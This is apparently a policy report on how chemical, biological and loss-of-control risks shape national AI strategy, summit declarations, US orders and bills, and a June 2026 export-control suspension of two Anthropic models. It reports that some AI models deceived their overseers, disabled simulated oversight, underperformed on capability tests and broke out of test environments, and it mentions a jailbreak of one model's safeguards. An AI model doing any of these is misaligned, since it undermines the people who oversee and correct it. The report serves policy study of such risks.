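# How chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks shape national AI strategy and sovereignty

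## What the two risks are and which government choices they affect

National AI policy covers ordinary matters such as research funding, data centres, schools and copyright. Since 2023, governments have also treated two risks from AI as matters of national security: people might use AI systems to help them make chemical or biological weapons, and operators might lose control of an AI system. Both risks mainly concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that handle many kinds of task, and especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Officials cite these risks when they fund domestic AI, restrict exports, choose suppliers and write rules for developers, but they draw quite different conclusions about what to do.

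### The two dangers

Chemical and biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help plan, make or deliver a chemical or biological weapon. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing in the office building next to the White House's West Wing. The tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if properly assembled, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. According to RAND, an American research institute, the briefing strongly affected security officials. It was weaker as evidence, because Casagrande was an expert and his demonstration could not show how much the chatbot would have helped an amateur.

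That gain is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as an internet search. Suppose two groups of beginners attempt the same harmless laboratory task, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and a chatbot. The difference between their results is the uplift. Dangerous information from a chatbot adds little if the same user would have found it elsewhere just as quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science that governments initiated at the first AI summit, explains that researchers mostly have to use harmless stand-in tasks because a realistic trial could violate national security laws or the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The report does not settle how large the risk is. Leading models match or beat experts on many tests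 of relevant knowledge, but the need to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures may still stop a novice.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They exclude the slower process in which people hand over so many decisions that they end up controlling very little. In a small-scale experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. No model escaped control, and the instruction arguably encouraged extreme behavior.

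A system can also go wrong without any such instruction. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that nobody intended. Specialists call this misalignment, and in a game it is harmless. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, but this was before the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents. Experts disagree to an unusual degree about loss of control, with some considering human extinction a plausible outcome and others finding the whole scenario implausible.

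### A culprit or a fault

Bengio and colleagues classify chemical and biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. This classification affects policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, advises policymakers to ask whether any proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor.

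Misuse involves a person who means harm, and states have long experience of keeping dangerous things from such people. Several measures can restrict their access to dangerous capabilities. Developers can train models to refuse certain requests and can filter their outputs. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen customers' orders. Governments can go further and bar some users from the most capable models.

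Loss of control may not involve anyone who intends harm. It can begin inside the developer, during training or internal use, before any customer has access to the model, so a rule about who may buy access would not prevent it. Supervising development itself might help. Somebody has to test the system, decide what it may connect to and which actions it may take without approval, and keep a working means of shutting it down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula familiar from national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and notes that loss of control blurs the distinction between threat and vulnerability. Poor oversight is a vulnerability, and through it the AI system can become the threat.

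The two risks overlap. A person could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control. Some models have also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A government that wants to limit access to dangerous models relies on these tests to identify them, and a poorly controlled model may distort the results.

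The weight a government gives each risk also depends on its view of AI. FAS distinguishes three views: that AI is largely a mirage, that it is powerful but "normal", like electricity, and that it is heading towards autonomous systems more capable than people. Chemical and biological misuse is already a serious concern under the second view, since it requires only that malicious people get access to a useful tool. Severe loss of control is mostly a concern under the third. Two governments can therefore read the same test results and disagree about which laws they need, and the disagreement may never become clear because neither has said what it expects AI to become.

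### Four choices

The most expensive decision the two risks affect is whether to build frontier capability at home. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A government with domestic developers may learn early what new models can do and have time to prepare defences, including medical ones, but it also adds another laboratory that could lose control of its systems.

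A state that does not build its own AI must decide how much to rely on foreign models. The foreign developer decides which requests a model refuses and who keeps access to it, and the developer's government may influence both decisions. If the state connects such a model to its power grid or ministries, it takes on faults that nobody in the country has been able to examine.

States that already have the technology must decide what to let out of the country. Their main legal tool is export control, which restricts the supply of goods, software, technology or services to foreign countries or persons. The hardest case is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's and run it without outside monitoring. The risk of misuse weighs heavily in this decision,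 but so do the benefits of openness for researchers with little money and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign provider.

Supervision of developers remains largely voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but by the end of that year only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Beijing group, used public information to compare the readiness of 24 countries as of August 2026. Most had institutions in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. That gap matters most for loss of control, because the early warnings are likely to occur inside companies, out of public sight.

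### Three meanings of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to use, inspect and govern the AI it relies on without another state's permission. The term covers several aims that call for different policies. One is ownership, where the state or its companies possess the models and the computers that run them. Another is assured access, where the supplier may be foreign so long as nobody can cut off the supply. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, favoured something close to this in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which asked for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data. A third aim is the ability to inspect and govern AI. British ministers promised something similar in a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, saying their institute would test models "wherever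 they come from, open or closed".

A country can have one of these without the others. If a ministry runs a foreign open-weight model in its own data centre, no outsider can switch the model off, but the ministry may employ nobody able to find out what it can do. A country with excellent testers but no computers of its own may understand a foreign model thoroughly and still lose access to it suddenly. These gaps matter most for middle powers, states with substantial technical and economic strength but no leading frontier developer.

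The two risks also affect these aims differently. A supplier worried about chemical or biological weapons wants to be able to withdraw access, which conflicts with a buyer's wish for assured access. For loss of control, being able to inspect a model seems to matter more than owning it, since a state does not make a model safer by owning it.

### The two dangers in official texts, 2023 to 2026

The international AI summits began, according to TIME, as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and expresses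 special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention weapons. The participants committed to building a shared understanding of the risks and developing their "respective" policies, which left each government free to draw its own conclusions.

Ministers were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the European Union, with a separate paragraph for each risk. The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They wrote that it could also pose severe risks if it were able or prone to evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating itself without human approval.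 The criterion for chemical and biological weapons covers terrorists and criminals but not states' own weapons programmes, though the ministers reaffirmed the treaties that bind states. They planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which such risks become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. UK officials described this as the first agreement of its kind in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings, but China did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

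The emphasis had shifted by the Paris summit of February 2025, where sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined for different reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites a British spokesperson's complaint that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked the statement's focus on multilateralism and inclusivity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance told delegates too much regulation could kill the industry.

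On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the country's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter of 24 February to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are harms committed by people. His written statement to Parliament the same day warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The new name changed which risks ministers put first, and perhaps whom they hoped to persuade, but loss of control remained part of the institute's work.

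The Delhi summit of February 2026 produced the widest agreement, a non-binding declaration without concrete commitments. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations backed it. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian reference site Vikaspedia, gives a later count of 91 endorsers and lists respect for national sovereignty among the themes. On security, the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration required little of the United States, which signed it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had said the day before the text came out that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) reports.

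The scientific reports continued to cover both risks while the summit texts grew vaguer. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out the same month as the Delhi declaration. China is on its list of governments that nominated advisers, but the United States is not. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devoted a section to assessing loss-of-control risk. In November, the World Internet Conference group ranked misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns and put loss of control among catastrophic risks whose triggers remain poorly understood. Its misuse category covers all kinds of crime, so the ranking is weak evidence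 of how pressing the group considers chemical or biological weapons in particular.

### Why cyber risk keeps entering the story

Attacks on computer systems are a third danger, and they prompted the strongest state interventions of 2026, including the June order that cut foreign users off two American models. This is partly because of the evidence for the danger. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Officials can also have someone check whether a model can break into a test system, whereas nobody can lawfully run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon.

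Cyber capability is also relevant to both of the other dangers. Criminals can misuse it, which suggests limiting access. Bengio and colleagues count offensive cyber skills among the capabilities that could help an AI system resist attempts to shut it down. Governments want the same skills for defence, because the methods used to find flaws and exploit them can help repair them too. Restricting a model that can hack therefore immediately weakens the security of anyone who loses access, including allies. Official lists such as Kyle's put cyber-attacks alongside chemical and biological weapons, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which danger prompted a government to act.

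## The case for leading and controlling access: the United States

The leading frontier developers are American, and the US government treats that lead as a way to keep safe as well as a source of power. On this view, the world is safest when American companies reach each dangerous capability first and Washington has a say in who may use it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". A country that sees a capability first can prepare for it before its adversaries have it.

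The best example so far came in the spring of 2026, when the American developer Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to roughly 50 vetted partners. According to R&D World (2026), Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and the model flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws across all the partners. Not all of those flaws had necessarily been fixed, but defenders plainly gained time. If Anthropic had put Mythos on open sale, attackers could have started searching for the same flaws as soon as defenders did. A head start of the same length would help less in biology, because a company can distribute a software patch in days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer.

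A lead also gives the United States technology to offer other countries. America's AI Action Plan calls for exporting American chips, models and standards together to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and says that failing to meet that demand would be "an unforced error" that would send those countries to rivals. It would also deny adversaries advanced computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that favours extending the American advantage, saw a conflict between publicly calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Its analysts had already noticed anxiety in foreign capitals about dependence on American cloud companies.

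Finally, advocates count regulation as a possible danger, because if strict rules slow American companies and a rival overtakes them, the United States loses its say over access. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that in July 2025 the White House described a race, mainly with China, that it expected to win by leaving companies alone.

This reasoning applies better to chemical and biological misuse than to loss of control. A lead may keep a dangerous tool away from terrorists for a while, but it does nothing to keep the tool under its owner's control, and the leading developer is likely to face a control failure first. Advocates can answer that a country well ahead has time to slow down and test. That is true only if the lead is real and someone chooses to use it for safety. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, who thinks Beijing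 may be closer to its own Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope".

### Testing and biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

The plan gives the job of finding dangerous capabilities to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI is to work with developers and specialists from other agencies to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also examines adversaries' models for backdoors, other malicious behaviour and foreign influence, so its work serves both safety and competition.

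Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, and bipartisan legislation would write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until that legislation passes, another secretary could presumably reorganise or close it. The value of CAISI's biological testing will also depend on what it chooses to test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI first rank the outcomes it fears, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. Tests chosen because they are easy to run may measure textbook biology well but reveal little about pandemic risk.

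The plan's biosecurity chapter is short and mostly concerns materials. Federally funded institutions could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce these requirements rather than rely on voluntary promises. Suppliers would share data about suspicious customers. The only other recommendation is that CAISI and the security agencies keep their model evaluations up to date. None of this restricts what developers may release. The government would learn what models can do and try to stop attackers when they order materials.

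Trump's AI plan treats loss of control mainly as a research problem, in a chapter on interpretability, control and robustness. It proposes a research programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* welcomes the programme because even a model's creators often cannot explain its output. The plan also has a chapter on encouraging open-weight models, which is in tension with a policy of controlling access.

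### The order of 2 June 2026

Mythos changed attitudes in Washington. Klare sees in the two directives of June 2026 a "more cautious, custodial stance" than the administration had taken before. President Donald Trump signed one of them, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Most of the order concerns defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against attack, and only one section deals with the release of frontier models.

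That section gave three departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The section gives Commerce only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and the order does not mention CAISI. For these models, the order gives an intelligence agency the lead role that the 2025 plan had given a civilian testing office.

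A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government then choose together. The release to partners may come well before the public release. R&D World reports that the limit came down from 90 days.

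All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Keeping the benchmark classified means adversaries learn less about what American officials fear, but allies, most researchers and the public cannot check where the threshold is set.

Neither biological risk nor loss-of-control risk triggers anything in the order. A model that gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, or one that deceived its developer, would fall outside it unless the model also passed the cyber threshold. The cyber benchmark covers some of the skills a system would need to resist shutdown, but the NSA has no instruction to look for a tendency to resist. The access period also depends on a planned release, so a developer can run a powerful model internally for months before the government would see it.

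On biology, companies have already gone further than the order. R&D World reports that in April 2026 OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. OpenAI made that decision itself and could reverse it without asking the NSA.

### Control of the supplier

On 5 June, Trump signed the accompanying memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and is mainly meant to get the newest models to them faster and from several suppliers. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

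The memorandum requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is roughly the opposite of what specialists mean by loss of control. Agencies must prioritise research on controllability, and intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. These duties apply only to the government's own systems. A classified annex may contain more.

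The policy treats the company that supplies the model as at least as much of a risk. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of no more than a year. Klare connects this to a dispute in February, when Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its Claude models in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

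The American government has thus demanded for itself the assured access that its own policy makes hard to promise to allies.

### The Accord and "super intelligence"

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and centred on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

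Under Executive Order 14434, issued the same day, federal agencies now say "super intelligence" where they used to say AI. Elsewhere the term has a much narrower meaning. The Associated Press, for example, uses it for models that exceed human-level intelligence, which some members of Congress want to ban. A federal announcement about super intelligence may therefore concern ordinary software rather than the models that a bill to ban superintelligence would cover.

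### What the states count as a catastrophe

Congress has not acted, but California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers that cover the dangers the June order leaves out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules. All the American bills in the comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control. The European Union's rules are broader and also include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

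California's SB 53 is among the laws that name loss of control. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic drew on California's wording for a draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm adds that AI has not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, judging by the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed.

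California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to be open about how they handle chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that openness alone is not enough to prevent harm. It cites an expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which found that evidence on these risks had grown within a few months of the report's first draft.

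The federal government has pushed back against state AI laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026), and a draft House bill would have overridden certain state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding state laws.

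### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats take over in January but will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by a president who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

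The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require audits scaled to a company's revenue and resources and create an under secretary of commerce to license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this power extends to development and internal use as well as deployment. It would therefore cover the stage at which loss of control may begin, which the June order misses.

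The bill's reporting rules go further in the same direction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, counts four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls (outside a test meant to provoke it), and loss of control. The commentator, who is not a lawyer, thinks this would cover any model that escapes its testing environment. If so, regulators would hear about near misses that now become public only when a company chooses to disclose them.

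Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

One November proposal would set hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It probably comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, although their announcement does not mention hazard levels. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.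 States could adopt stronger rules. Senator Mark Warner's separate SAFE AI Act would have the national standards institute run a process for testing models.

Other proposals differ most clearly on when the government could stop a model and who would give the order. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the broadest list of triggers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop advanced AI development before writing the rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

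| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who would decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Attempts by an AI system to hide capabilities or evade shutdown; at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; loss of control | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting intelligence and commerce officials | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
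| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An automatic pause for systems above a set amount of training computation, until a new department has its staff and rules; a ban on superintelligence | Congress, then a Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Standard |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk above California's thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Baker Botts |

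Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has an obvious interest in that clause because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

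None of these bills has become law, and there is not yet agreement on which parts could. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. Associated Press's summary of the framework's requests to Congress covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education, but not weapons or loss of control.

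### Voluntary and improvised control

Critics mainly object that the American approach is neither strict nor predictable. A developer can decline to show the NSA its model, and the Accord gives nobody a legal right to an audit. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because their behavior becomes harder to explain. If she is right, the case for relying on a company's own account weakens with each generation of models.

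The same government can also be very strict without warning. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any permit system, officials cut off foreign users' access to two American models. A company could have taken part in the voluntary scheme in good faith and still not known this was coming. Klare describes an administration that "struggles to devise a clear policy". The uncertainty is worse for foreign governments because they have no say when the Americans choose trusted partners.

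Supporters of voluntary agreements reply that law is too slow. A tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July and will have to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress convenes. At the 2026 pace, a leading laboratory will have released three or four models in between. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, concludes that voluntary agreements are necessary so that somebody can at least measure the risk. The NSA can also change its threshold without a vote. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

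The speed of AI development justifies keeping technical thresholds out of a statute, but it doesn't justify making participation optional, because Congress could require developers to submit their models and let an agency update the tests. Some of the delay is also political, since state legislatures have passed laws on the same technology. In September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislation could not be rushed.

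Much of the necessary testing does not exist, which is a more awkward problem for both sides. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the central requirements of a proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing them would take years, so a law passed in early 2027 could order audits before anyone knows how to carry them out. This may help explain why the June order covers only cyber capability, which is easier to test. But it does not justify leaving the other risks to volunteers, who would also lack an agreed measure of loss of control.

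## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off two American models

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its AI models, and the company switched both off for all users. It was the first known case of the US government using export controls against a particular frontier model, and there was no exception for allies.

### Eighteen days in June

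Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 passed sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, according to the Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test these safeguards before the launch.

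The dispute began on Thursday evening, when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account. At least five other companies also called officials. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

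Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes him as requiring a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties. In this body of law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore covered some of Anthropic's own researchers, and would cover a German engineer on a work visa in Seattle.

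Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

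Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations even after the licence requirement ended, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to readmit its other partners, including those abroad. Foreign banks and ministries that hoped to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems therefore still had no access at first.

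The Commerce Department also kept the power to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. A foreign customer's access now depends partly on whether an American company keeps its commitments to the American government, and the customer has no influence over either.

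### From chips to weights to use

Until 2025, American export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. That January, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended them to the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced closed models. Weights suit export control fairly well because they are a file that someone can steal, sell or carry abroad.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had complained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the move more cautiously as a policy of non-enforcement, but either way the rule was not restraining anyone by June 2026.

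The June directive went further than the abandoned rule because Lutnick's letter covered use of the running model as well as its weights. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users of Fable 5, who send requests to a server and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that such a control would have reached mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

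Nationality matters because of an older rule on "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its Ohio laboratory, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. The rule makes sense for blueprints, since an engineer can carry the knowledge home. For an AI service, the rule requires the supplier to know every user's citizenship. A law firm's guide on Mondaq warns that the duty could extend to contractors and to automated tools that pass a foreign employee's requests to the model without the employee knowing which model answers.

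### The legal authority

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

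The second provision is a poor match for the order because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the licence requirement also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

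A more basic legal dispute is whether using a model counts as an export at all. Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, provided no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the rules on software, under which a deemed export can involve source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run. The regulations exclude object code even though an expert can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

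The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model's abilities, giving someone access starts to look like transferring technology. Harvard Law Review argues that sharing object code does not count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology from it, so access to a chatbot should not count as one either.

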